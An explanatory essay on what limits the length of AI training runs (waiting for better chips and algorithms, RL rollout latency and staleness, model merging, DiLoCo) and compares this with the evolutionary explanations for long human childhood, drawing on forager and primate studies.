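If AI systems now speed up AI research, the gain from waiting is rising and the best run length is falling. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks looking for such a speed-up at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. This suggests faster algorithmic progress, but METR measured performance on tasks, while the formula uses the amount of arithmetic saved. Some of the gains may also come from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, which a developer can apply to an existing model without starting again.

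A second METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from late November 2026, deals with pretraining directly. It fits two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI's chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), where loss is called log-perplexity. The data cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

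Algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times as fast now, because loss depends on the compute in each run as well as on how well the developer uses it. A much larger run lowers the loss even with old algorithms. In the Chinchilla formula, loss also falls towards a floor, and each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress would require knowing how much compute went into each of OpenAI's models.

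The break may also have a more mundane explanation. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare chips. On that account, the steep part of the line mostly reflects OpenAI catching up, and it will flatten again. That fits the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also mentions possible measurement problems, including a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens and a small test sample.

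Loss also measures only part of progress. Jared Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress this leaves out, using 19 reasoning models with public parameters. Among models whose pretrained versions had the same loss, scores on a combined capability index rose 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall.

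If the OpenAI data reflect faster algorithmic progress, the best run length is now shorter, but if they reflect catching up by using more chips, it is about the same as before. If two years of improvements arrived together, the data are evidence against the smooth progress that the formula assumes. A developer who expects a jump next month should wait for it, and one who has just had a jump should start immediately, whatever the average rate of progress.

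### Do developers behave this way?

In 2023, students mentored by Epoch AI researchers tested the argument on 95 past training runs. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, and exceeded only the strictest limit, then calculated as 5.4 months. The limits had therefore held up fairly well.

The reasoning behind the limits held up less well. The formula assumes that developers buy the newest chips when they start, but the average run used a GPU design 2.5 years old and so got about half the speed that its money could have bought. The trade-off also implies that longer runs should use worse chips than shorter ones, but within almost every year they did not. The larger and longer runs showed the same pattern. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the students that progress in chips and algorithms was too hard to predict to plan around. The students were more than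 95% confident that the argument did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, but they still found its limits plausible.

Part of the mismatch comes from how companies buy chips. New designs appear every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually would not give a developer access to a newer chip. Developers also keep their chips after a run ends. Epoch AI looked at the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that were no longer used to train the ten largest models of the day. The median design trained its last such model 3.9 years after its release. If performance per dollar improved 1.35-fold a year, the best new chips would by then have offered about three times as much performance for the same money. This measures a design's last use rather than its typical use, but it shows that companies do not retire chips as soon as better ones are on sale.

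In the formula, a short run wastes money because the developer has paid for chips that then do little work. But if the chips can do other work before and after the run, or if the developer rents them, the run costs only the chip-hours it uses. Renting 10,000 chips for 100 days costs the same as renting 100,000 for ten days. Sevilla and colleagues accept that renters should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a great many chips. Under the formula, such a developer has no reason to train for months. The developer still can't make the run very short, because only so many chips are available at one time, dividing the work among them loses efficiency and, eventually, the run reaches the serial floor.

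Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition justifies assuming a deadline. Developers start runs at many different times without planning around the formula, but in any quarter the largest new model should come from a developer that trained for close to the best length. Companies that train for much longer or shorter would fall behind. This is a better argument than one that assumes careful planning, and the students' evidence about planning does not refute it. But a company that does a short run would lose little ground to competitors, because the optimum is so flat. When the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run on chips bought for it alone still gets about two-thirds of the maximum effective compute. A company can easily make up the difference by spending 50% more.

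Sevilla replied to the students that the argument still gave a compelling upper limit on training length, and expected a limit of around a year to be roughly binding while chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. But Sevilla said developers choose the actual length mostly by weighing the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

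The reply concedes most of the students' point about behavior. The formula is best taken as explaining why runs of several years make no sense. Whether a run lasts three months or nine depends on other things.

### Continuing or starting again

The waiting argument assumes that a developer cannot easily carry an old run over to a new recipe. OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt to do so with OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2 in teams of five. It trained the system from June 2018 to April 2019. The game changed during those ten months, and the team kept enlarging and redesigning the network. After each of about twenty major changes, the engineers transferred the learned parameters into the new version instead of starting again. The system beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

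OpenAI then trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. It took about two months and 20% of the compute, and won 98% of its games against the original.

Knowing the final design at the outset would have saved eight months, but the design came out of those ten months of work. OpenAI estimated that starting again after every major change would have taken 40 months. It was therefore better to continue the run while the design kept changing, and to start again once it had settled.

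A company that trains language models can find a recipe with less compute by testing changes on small models before the main run. That makes a single fresh run with a settled recipe more attractive than ten months of repairs. But successive generations of language models have so much in common that starting again may save less than the fivefold difference in Dota. Nobody has published a comparable rerun at the scale of a current frontier model.

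A half-trained model moved to new chips also leaves part of their capacity unused, because it was shaped for the old ones. A new design usually has more memory and may handle different number formats, which changes the best layer width and batch size. When enough capacity goes unused to justify a new model, the developer can adopt all the accumulated algorithmic improvements at the same time.

### Failures, schedules and experiments

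Long runs on large clusters break down often. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook from training its OPT model, when the team could not train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 servers before failures needed attention. Such breakdowns do not necessarily favor short runs. The expected number of chip failures depends on chips multiplied by days, so a run on twice as many chips for half the time has about as many failures, and each one may stop a larger cluster. The danger in a long run is that a mistake in the recipe or the code may go unnoticed for weeks, and all the work done after the mistake may be lost.

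Product schedules favor short runs. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year. According to Epoch AI, a larger pretraining run would have taken several months, with further training to follow, and the whole process would have required too much time or too many of the chips that OpenAI needed for experiments. OpenAI instead put more compute into the later stages of training, which brought a better model to market sooner.

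Experiments use most of the chips that companies devote to research. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly later periods, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy.

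If OpenAI's spending had been level through 2024, 9.6% of it would correspond to about five weeks of work for all its research chips. The company could therefore in principle have finished its final runs much sooner by stopping everything else, but it would have learned nothing from experiments in the meantime, and experiments determine how good the next recipe is. Competition for chips can thus limit a run's total compute, and it can also lengthen the run if the company gives it only a modest share of the cluster. Companies avoid giving a run a large share of the cluster for a long time.

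### If runs stop getting longer

Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for when they reach the nine-month limit is August 2025 to September 2029, so they could have reached it already or could take almost three more years.

Longer runs have multiplied training compute without more chips. If runs stop lengthening and nothing else changes, compute after three years will be about 2.7 times smaller than if they had kept lengthening by 40% a year ($1.4^3 \approx 2.7$). To keep up the old pace, developers would have to increase the number or speed of their chips by 40% a year on top of the growth already under way. Epoch AI suggests that they could build clusters faster or spread one run over several sites.

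A fixed run length would bring the limits on dividing the work closer, because any further increase in compute has to come from finer division or faster chips. The latency limit on a nine-month run changes only if batches grow or delays shrink. The minimum serial time therefore matters only because waiting and competition lead developers to stop after months. A developer willing to train for decades could train a far larger model under the same latency constraints.

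If progress in chips and algorithms slowed, developers would gain less by waiting, and longer runs would become worthwhile again. At 1.35-fold progress in chips and 1.5-fold in algorithms, the formula gives a limit of 17 months.

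## Experience that takes real time, and copies that learn in parallel

Pretraining text already exists, so chips can process it as fast as they can do the arithmetic. In RL on long tasks, the model has to produce its own experience. During one rollout on a programming task, it might write code, run the tests, wait for them to finish, read the errors and try again. A model's learning most resembles a child's here, because a child who plants a bean also has to wait for it to grow.

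### The length of an attempt as a limit

In the simplest form of RL, each gradient step uses rollouts from the current model, so the step has to wait for them. If a rollout takes two hours and the update takes no time, a 90-day run fits 1,080 steps in sequence. If a rollout takes a day because it has to wait for an experiment, the run fits 90 steps. By comparison, K2-Horizon's 32B model took 1.1 million steps in pretraining alone.

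More chips hardly shorten a rollout, because the model generates tokens one at a time and each command depends on the result of the previous one. *LEGO-RL* (2026) gives timings for 3,699 attempts at coding tasks. The average attempt took 920 seconds, and the agent spent 91% of that time writing and running commands. Setting up the task and checking the result took about 7%.

The slowest attempts determine how long a training step takes, because many RL methods score an attempt by comparing it with others at the same task. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, trained models at Alibaba to build whole software projects from written descriptions. With a 122-billion-parameter model, the average attempt took 1.93 hours. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the last finished after 2.96 hours on average. For nearly 10% of tasks, the last attempt took at least four hours. Each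 step used 32 tasks, so a step that waited for all of them would almost always take at least four hours, and at most 540 such steps fit into 90 days.

Attempts also get longer as models improve. Over one LEGO-RL run, the average attempt grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens, mostly because the model took more turns. When Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship on the same kind of task, 61% of tasks took at least four hours, though they had also raised the time limit, which explains some of the difference. Still, the serial part of RL can evidently grow as the model improves, for reasons unrelated to layers or batch sizes.

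Current runs are too short for this limit to stop them. K2-Horizon's tool-use training took 100 steps, the LEGO-RL runs took 126, and the reported run of Alibaba's flagship took 48. At four hours a step, 100 steps take about 17 days. The limit would matter for a developer who wanted thousands of steps, or tasks that take days.

### Updating before the attempts finish

Asynchronous RL avoids the wait by running attempts and updates at the same time on different chips. The trainer updates the model whenever enough attempts have finished, while others continue. By the time a long attempt ends, the model has changed, so the next update uses the behavior of an older version. The number of updates between the two versions is the attempt's staleness.

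A limit on staleness gives a new bound on the number of steps. Suppose a rollout takes time $R$ and developers accept a staleness of at most $k$. The update that uses the rollout can come no earlier than $R$ after the rollout began, and at most $k+1$ updates fit into that time, including the update itself. A run of length $T$ therefore has

$$\text{steps} \le (k+1)\,\frac{T}{R}.$$

With $k=0$ this gives the 1,080 steps above. *K2-Horizon* sets the maximum staleness at 5 for its asynchronous runs, which would allow 6,480 steps with two-hour rollouts. But a new attempt can learn only from attempts that have already finished, so 90 days still fit at most 1,080 two-hour attempts in a row, each starting with the lessons of the one before. The K2 Team loosened this limit a little by loading new parameters between the turns of an unfinished attempt, so that later turns come from a newer model.

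To correct for staleness, the K2 Team weighted each token by the current model's probability of writing it divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. A token that the current model is 1.5 times as likely to write counts 1.5 times as much. The team capped the weight at 2 to stop a few tokens from dominating the update, so the correction is only partial. It also discarded every attempt that contained a token more than five updates old. This rule removes long attempts most often, and the hardest tasks require long attempts. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gentler rule, under which training ignores the tokens that are too old and uses the rest of the attempt.

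Short attempts also finish first, so the early batches of an asynchronous run would contain mostly short ones. The model might then learn a false connection between length and success. The Solar developers therefore generated several batches' worth of attempts before the first update.

| System | Experience | Step time, rollouts and updates in turn | Step time, overlapping | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
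| *LEGO-RL* | coding tasks, 15 minutes on average | 2.5 hours | 1.0 hour | 2.5 times |
| *Frontis-MA1* (2026) | machine-learning programs that must run | 97 minutes | 51 minutes | 1.9 times |
| Wang and colleagues, 122B | building software, 1.9 hours on average | 1.9 hours | 1.3 hours | 1.4 times |
| Wang and colleagues, 2.4T | building software, often over four hours | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.2 times |

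The two LEGO-RL runs used chips of different speeds, and correcting for that reduces the speed-up to 1.9 times. In Wang's comparison, the system that took turns made several updates from each round of attempts, which is why its steps were so much shorter than the slowest attempts. Wang and colleagues' own system moves groups of machines from running attempts to training as attempts finish. An ordinary asynchronous system, which kept a fixed set of chips for each job, was the slowest of the three. With the flagship, it needed 134.6 hours for 48 steps, against 91.5 for the system that took turns and 75.4 for the new system. All three had the same average staleness, so the gain came from keeping chips busy. For agents that use websites, *AsyncWebRL* (2026) reports training 2.4 to 2.9 times faster than the best earlier open system.

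These speed-ups come mostly from better use of hardware. A LEGO-RL step ran eight attempts at each of about 64 tasks, roughly 130 hours of attempts in total, in one hour. Even in the asynchronous runs, the trainer spent 41% to 66% of its time waiting for rollouts. More machines would have shortened the steps, but only to about the length of the longest attempts, which was about an hour.

Researchers still dispute how much staleness harms learning. *ThunderSync* (2026) describes a way to speed up RL without staleness. The trainer computes the gradient for each part of an attempt as soon as that part can no longer change, then adds the parts up at the end, which gives the same update as ordinary training. Training reached the same performance up to 1.9 times faster than when the trainer waited, and with 128 GPU-hours of compute it scored up to 2.47 percentage points higher than asynchronous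 training. So staleness did some harm, at least when compute was limited. Unlike asynchronous training, however, ThunderSync cannot update the model in less time than the slowest attempt takes.

*Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that asynchrony does little harm, but for a method that tries random changes to the parameters and moves towards the ones that score well. The experiments used one model on one simulated shopping site, so they are weak evidence about ordinary RL. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness an attempt gathers while the model is producing it from the staleness it gathers afterwards, in the queue for training. Better scheduling can shorten the queue, but the staleness gathered during the attempt depends largely on the attempt's length, and is probably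 most of the total for attempts of several hours.

### Pooling the experience of many copies

A child has one experience at a time, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and combine everything they experience into one gradient. In Wang's runs with the 122-billion-parameter model, each step drew on 512 attempts. Twelve steps took 16 hours, but their attempts would have taken about 16 months one after another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 80 million rollouts across twelve training jobs. If each had lasted only a minute, a single learner would have needed 152 years to complete them.

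Pooling experience from many copies greatly shortens the time for each step, but it reduces the number of steps only up to the critical batch size. That size can be very large for hard tasks, as the Dota experiments showed. The copies in a batch also start from nearly the same model, and none can build on what another has just learned until the next update.

Copies also can't learn a task by this method, however many there are, if none of them ever succeeds. Comparing attempts that all get the same score gives no direction for the update. In a screening of LEGO-RL's candidate tasks, another model failed 73% of them in all four tries and solved 13% every time. A model trained on a random sample of these tasks did not improve, while one trained on tasks of medium difficulty did. Even among the selected tasks, the share that gave no signal rose from 45% to 51% during one run, because the model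 came to solve more of them every time.

K2-Horizon's training on office work shows the strengths and limits of pooling experience across copies. At the start, a single attempt succeeded 73% of the time, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 91% of tasks. By the end, those figures were 89% and 98%. Most of the gain came from learning to do reliably what some copies could already do, though the share of tasks that all 32 copies failed also fell, from 9% to 2%.

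### Merging models that trained apart

Developers can also train copies on different subjects and then merge them. The K2 Team did this with the five copies of its flagship model, training one each on search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Training them one after another would have taken up to 23 days instead of 4.7, and merging took a few minutes.

Merging works because the experts begin with identical parameters and change them only slightly. The simplest merge averages the five experts' parameters, which shrinks a change made by only one expert to a fifth of its size. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) identifies this dilution as the reason older merging methods damage RL-trained models, and proposes averaging each parameter only over the experts that changed it. If one expert moved a parameter by 0.001 and the other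 four left it alone, the merged model gets the full 0.001.

The K2 Team used this rule for the parts of the flagship that process only some tokens. For the matrices that process every token, which all the experts had changed, it used the method in *ISO* (2026). A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different directions. The method keeps the original amounts of stretching and combines the experts' small rotations of the directions, weighted to avoid counting a shared change several times. In K2-Horizon, the typical rotation was 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the expert.

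| Test | Before RL | Expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Banking customer service ($\tau^3$-Banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Professional work (GDPval) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Expert-level questions (HLE) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 37.8 | no expert | 46.1 |

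The merged model kept nearly all of each gain except on the banking test, where it lost about a third. It beat the expert on three tests. Its command-line score rose by eight points, although no expert had trained for those tasks.

Merging usually works less well than this. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) says merged models often fall short, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) warns that they can behave inconsistently and need more training to become coherent. The K2 Team fine-tuned its merged model partly to repair gaps found in its evaluations.

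*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares merging with two alternatives. The first is to train one model on all the subjects together, so that what it learns in one can help immediately in another, though subjects can also interfere with each other. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), joint training on three kinds of task repeatedly made a model worse at following strict instructions, so its developers trained three experts and merged them. The second alternative is distillation, in which a new "student" model attempts the tasks and each expert corrects it in its own subject. Beam's merged student beat its coding teacher on five of six coding tests. However, distillation adds another round of training after the experts have finished, and on long tasks the student's attempts take hours.

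Merging saves serial time only when the subjects do not depend on one another. For its smaller models, the K2 Team found that a coding expert did better if it started from a copy that had already trained on mathematics. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and then coding, twice, because more mathematics alone had made its performance collapse. Training on both subjects at the same time and merging would have been quicker, but the second subject would have lost the benefit of the first, as it would for any learner whose skills build on one another.

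### Training groups that combine at intervals

Pretraining has its own way of letting copies learn apart, which is the DiLoCo method that Min tested. In local SGD, the simpler method it refines, the groups of chips average their parameters after each round of separate training on different text. DiLoCo instead treats the average change as if it were a gradient. If $M$ groups start from parameters $\theta$ and group $m$ ends at $\theta_m$ after, say, 30 steps, the combined change is

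$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m).$$

A second optimizer then moves $\theta$ against $\Delta$, with momentum from earlier rounds, and every group continues from the result.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how this affects loss. They tuned DiLoCo and ordinary training separately on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the rules they fitted to those results to train two larger models. The table gives the change in loss relative to ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

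| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for large runs. But a 1.1% higher loss is still not trivial. By the same fits, making the model 11% smaller would raise the loss by about the same amount.

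DiLoCo saves serial steps because it tolerates larger batches. For a 2.4-billion-parameter model, the fitted rules put the best total batch at about 2.4 times the ordinary size with two groups and 3.5 times with eight, which reduces the number of sequential steps by the same factor. Part of this gain comes from the extra momentum, since even DiLoCo with one group allowed a batch 1.7 times as large. The best batch then grew only as the number of groups to the power 0.34, so halving the number of steps takes about eight times as many groups, and cutting them to a quarter would take about 64 times as many. Min's smaller gain, at most a third of the steps on one test, came from repeated text and may be a better guide for developers running out of fresh data.

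Groups in ordinary DiLoCo wait for one another at every exchange. A Google team removed that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program collects parameters from whichever groups have reported and sends back the combined version while all the groups keep training. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained by eight groups did as well on tests as ordinarily trained ones. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop machines and add them back.

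The team also tested whether spare chips could speed up a run in progress. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four groups and added up to twelve more for half of the arithmetic. By Amdahl's law, quadrupling the chips for half the work should cut the time to $0.5 + 0.5/4$, or about 0.62 of the original. DiLoCo took 0.62, with no loss in test scores. Ordinary training took 0.80 with all twelve extra groups, and with fewer it was slower than with none, because it had to move the model and exchange gradients over long distances. DiLoCo therefore used the extra chips almost perfectly, at four to sixteen groups and a modest model size.

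### Copying a finished model

Every child has to spend years learning, because no one can transfer what a ten-year-old knows to a newborn. A developer, however, can copy a trained model in minutes. K2-Horizon's flagship takes up 758 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about ten minutes. Each copy has everything that months of training produced, so the developer needs that serial time only once, however many copies people use.

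A copy can also be trained further without repeating the pretraining. The LEGO-RL team trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on coding tasks. After 126 steps of an hour each, or about five days, its score on a test of fixing real software bugs had risen from 64.0% to 70.4%. Alibaba's next version of the same model scored 67.4%. *Frontis-MA1* applies the same approach to that next version. Training on programs that build machine-learning models raised its average score on a set of data-science competitions from 39% to 61%.

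Further training cannot easily change the size or design of the copied model, so at some point, as with OpenAI Five, it is better to start again. The new skill can also be narrow. KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, another model further trained for coding, scored 3.4 points higher than its starting model when both ran in the agent program Claude Code, but 0.4 points lower in another agent program. In one LEGO-RL run, the success rate rose on 1,135 training tasks and fell on 471. Some of those changes are due to chance, since the model attempted each task only eight times, but further training may also make a model lose some of its earlier abilities.

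## How long human childhood is, and the case that learning sets its length

To judge whether the time needed to learn explains the length of childhood, we need to know when humans mature compared with other apes, and what holds children back at each age.

### Ages in forager societies and in chimpanzees

Anthropologists usually measure human childhood among people who live mainly by hunting and gathering, because their diets and death rates are closer to those humans had before farming and modern medicine (*Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth*). *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) combined records from four such groups (the Ache of Paraguay, the Hadza of Tanzania, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the !Kung of southern Africa) and compared them with records of wild chimpanzees. Hillard Kaplan is an anthropologist, not the AI researcher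 Jared Kaplan. The table adds later estimates for foraging skill.

| | Human foragers | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Weaning | about 2.5 years | about 5 years |
| Producing as much food as they eat | mid- to late teens | 5 to 7 years |
| First birth | 19.7 years | 14.3 years |
| Foraging skill | hunting peaks in the early 30s | near adult level at weaning for most foods |
| Time between births | 41 months | 67 months |
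| Survival to age 15 | 60% | 35% |
| Further years expected at 15 | 39 | 15 |

Forager women first give birth at about 1.4 times the age chimpanzees do. The time from weaning to first birth differs more, at about 17 years against 9, because forager mothers wean early. First birth comes somewhat later than physical maturity. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* puts the first menstruation of !Kung girls at 16.6 years on average and their first birth at 19. Early cycles are often infertile, which probably explains the delay.

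The larger difference is who feeds the young. According to *The tempo of human childhood*, the other great apes nurse their infants until they can look after themselves. A chimpanzee then finds its own food for seven to nine years before it has offspring. Human children are weaned about three years before their first adult molars come through, so they need specially prepared food, and adults go on supplying much of what they eat into their teens. By 15, the children in Kaplan's sample had eaten over a quarter of the food they could expect to eat in their lives, but had acquired less than 5% of the food they could expect to acquire.

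Forager children also grow slowly. Between the ages of five and ten they gain about 2.1 kilograms a year, against 2.5 for chimpanzees. Biologists describe growth by the equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = A\,w^{0.75},$$

where $w$ is body weight in kilograms and $A$ measures how fast a species grows for its size. $A$ is about 1 for most mammals, 0.4 for the average primate and 0.2 for forager children of this age. A 20-kilogram child therefore gains about 1.9 kilograms a year, half of what a typical primate of that weight would gain.

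The age at which children can feed themselves is the least certain figure in the table. Kaplan and colleagues had food records by age for only three societies, and children in all three produced less than they ate until their mid- to late teens. Later researchers followed Hadza children on foraging trips instead of recording only what they brought back to camp. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (Hagen, 2026) reports that these children often gathered more calories in a day than an adult needs. A six-year-old collecting figs reportedly got 7,000 kilocalories.

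Fig-picking shows what a child can do when easy food is in season. Hawkes and Blurton Jones note that the Hadza's year-round staple is deeply buried tubers, which young children are not strong enough to dig up efficiently. The mid-teens figure is best taken as an average over a whole diet and a whole year. Even so, in Hagen's simulations, older children's foraging helped cover a large food shortage that their parents faced in midlife.

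### Childhood as an investment

Kaplan and colleagues explain the long dependence with embodied capital theory. Embodied capital is anything an animal builds into its body that helps it later, including muscle, immune defenses, coordination, knowledge and social ties. The idea comes from economics, where a student gives up wages now to earn more later. A young forager produces less food and delays reproduction while their family feeds a brain that uses a lot of energy, and the benefit comes in middle age.

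That return depends on the kind of food humans eat. *Evidence for the Adaptive Learning Function of Work and Work-Themed Play* (Lew-Levy and Boyette, 2018) cites an estimate that hunter-gatherers get 60% of their calories from rich foods that are hard to obtain, such as game and buried roots, while chimpanzees get 2%. Skilled adults can produce a lot of food this way. Ache men each brought in about 5,600 kilocalories a day, compared with about 1,100 for Ache women, and the men's surplus fed much of the group.

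In the theory, a long childhood and a long life reinforce each other. A large animal provides more meat than one family can eat, which encourages sharing, and sharing protects people who are ill or unlucky. With fewer deaths, more children live to use what they learned. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, likewise describe the large brain as an investment that uses resources early and brings benefits later.

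Kaplan and colleagues tested the logic with a mathematical model, in which natural selection chooses the length of the juvenile period, $t$, and the share of energy spent on staying alive, $\lambda$. It maximizes the energy an animal can expect to spend on reproduction over its life:

$$W = e^{-\mu t}\,(1-\lambda)\,\frac{P_a}{\mu - g}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the yearly death rate, so $e^{-\mu t}$ is the chance of surviving to adulthood. $P_a$ is food production at the start of adulthood, which rises with the time spent growing and learning. Production then grows at a rate $g$ a year as adults learn on the job. With a death rate of 2.5%, adult life lasts 40 years on average. If production grows by 1% a year, average production over an adult life equals 67 years at the starting level, instead of 40.

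For a given death rate, the best juvenile period satisfies

$$\frac{1}{P_a}\frac{\partial P_a}{\partial t} = \mu.$$

An animal should keep preparing as long as another year would raise its adult production by a larger percentage than its yearly risk of death. The argument about when to start a training run has the same structure, with progress in chips and algorithms in place of the risk of death.

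The model confirmed that a niche in which preparation pays off more leads to both longer childhoods and longer lives. But the condition also shows how hard it is to prove that learning is the cause:

- Suppose human intelligence doubled adult food production whatever the age of maturity. The percentage gained from another year would be unchanged, and so would the best length of childhood. Learning lengthens childhood directly only if the later years of preparation add a lot.
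- The rate of adult learning, $g$, does not appear in the condition. It can lengthen childhood only indirectly, by making survival more valuable, so that the animal invests more in staying alive.
- Growth and learning both raise $P_a$. The biologist Eric Charnov had already derived the same condition from body growth alone.

Lower mortality would also lengthen childhood, even if what there is to learn stayed the same. If death rates were constant, as the model assumes, the life expectancies in the table would imply annual rates of about 2.6% for foragers over 15 and 6.7% for chimpanzees. Chimpanzees should then stop preparing when another year adds less than 6.7% to adult production, and humans when it adds less than 2.6%. The chimpanzee rate may be too high, because the records include deaths from epidemics such as Ebola and polio.

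A convincing test of the learning explanation therefore has to separate skill from size and strength, and show that someone who matured earlier would have been a noticeably worse forager. Most studies don't fully do either.

### Orangutans and capuchins

The "needing to learn" hypothesis applies similar reasoning to primates in general. As Schuppli, Forss and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations*, larger-brained animals mature late because they have more skills to acquire. If so, at least some vital skills should reach adult level only shortly before first reproduction. Many birds fit this pattern, but most mammals do not, because they have to feed themselves as soon as they are weaned. Chimpanzees and gorillas have roughly adult diets and feeding speeds by about weaning, although chimpanzees master tool use and cooperative hunting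 well after it.

Orangutans are a good test because they first give birth later than any other non-human primate, at about 13 to 16 years, and mostly forage alone after weaning. Schuppli and colleagues studied 13 young animals at each of two sites, Tuanan in Borneo and Suaq in Sumatra, and compared them with their mothers. They recorded what the young ate, how fast they processed each food, and how directly they traveled through the forest.

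At Tuanan, where adult females eat about 170 different foods, the young shared 80% to 99% of their mother's diet by weaning. They matched adult speed on easy foods soon after weaning, but took about two-thirds of the juvenile period to do so on difficult foods, which need several steps, such as opening a pod and then removing the seed from its skin. Newly independent animals traveled as efficiently as their mothers. The animals had all of these skills before they first reproduced, while their arms kept growing until about that time.

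The study separated skill from strength fairly well, because the toughness and size of the fruit had no significant effect on the young animals' speed. It suggests that learning affects the age of weaning but not the age of first birth. Sumatran orangutans eat more complex foods than Bornean orangutans, wean later, and reach adult feeding speeds two to three years later. Much of the difference in speed disappeared once Schuppli and colleagues allowed for the complexity of the foods. The evidence that body size sets the age of reproduction is weaker, because the growth measurements came from few animals. The researchers also suggest that the two explanations may be linked, since energy used for learning may be unavailable for growth.

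Results from capuchin monkeys were more favorable to the learning hypothesis. Eadie (2015) followed 49 wild white-faced capuchins in Costa Rica for *Ontogeny of Foraging Competence in Capuchin Monkeys*, and counted how many bites of fruit they swallowed per second of searching, picking and processing. On easy fruits, young monkeys did about as well as adults or better. On difficult ones, every younger age group swallowed 30% to 41% as many bites per second as adults.

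Eadie made two comparisons to tell skill from strength. Adult males weigh about 45% more than adult females, but the two sexes ate difficult fruits at the same rate. Subadult females, aged five to seven, are nearly full-grown but ate them at only about a third of the adult female rate. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.052$). Together, these results suggest that experience matters beyond strength.

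The pattern across ages does not look much like a learning curve, however. Subadults did no better on difficult fruits than monkeys aged one to three, and only adults did better. Eadie suggests that monkeys may need to reach a threshold of skill before their performance improves, or that older juveniles may try difficult fruits in worse conditions. Adults may also get the better fruits because of their rank, which Eadie could not measure. Even if skill explains the gap, the study does not show that capuchins delay reproduction to acquire that skill.

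### Children's returns on easy and difficult foods

If learning explains the length of human childhood, children should take longest to become good at collecting the most difficult foods. Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, tested this with published data on 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. They treated fruit, fish and shellfish as easier to collect, and game and tubers as harder. In their model, unobserved skill rises with age, and food returns are proportional to skill raised to the power $\eta$. A child with half an adult's skill gets about 71% of adult returns when $\eta$ is 0.5, but only 25% when it is 2.

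Averaged over all foods, five-year-olds' foraging returns were about 20% of a 20-year-old's, and ten-year-olds' were about half. Returns on fruit rose quickly and levelled off at adult levels by adolescence, while returns on game and tubers were still rising at 20. The model gave an 89% probability that tubers depend more on skill than fruit does, and an 86% probability that game does. Hunting results varied so much between studies that the researchers advise caution about hunting as a category.

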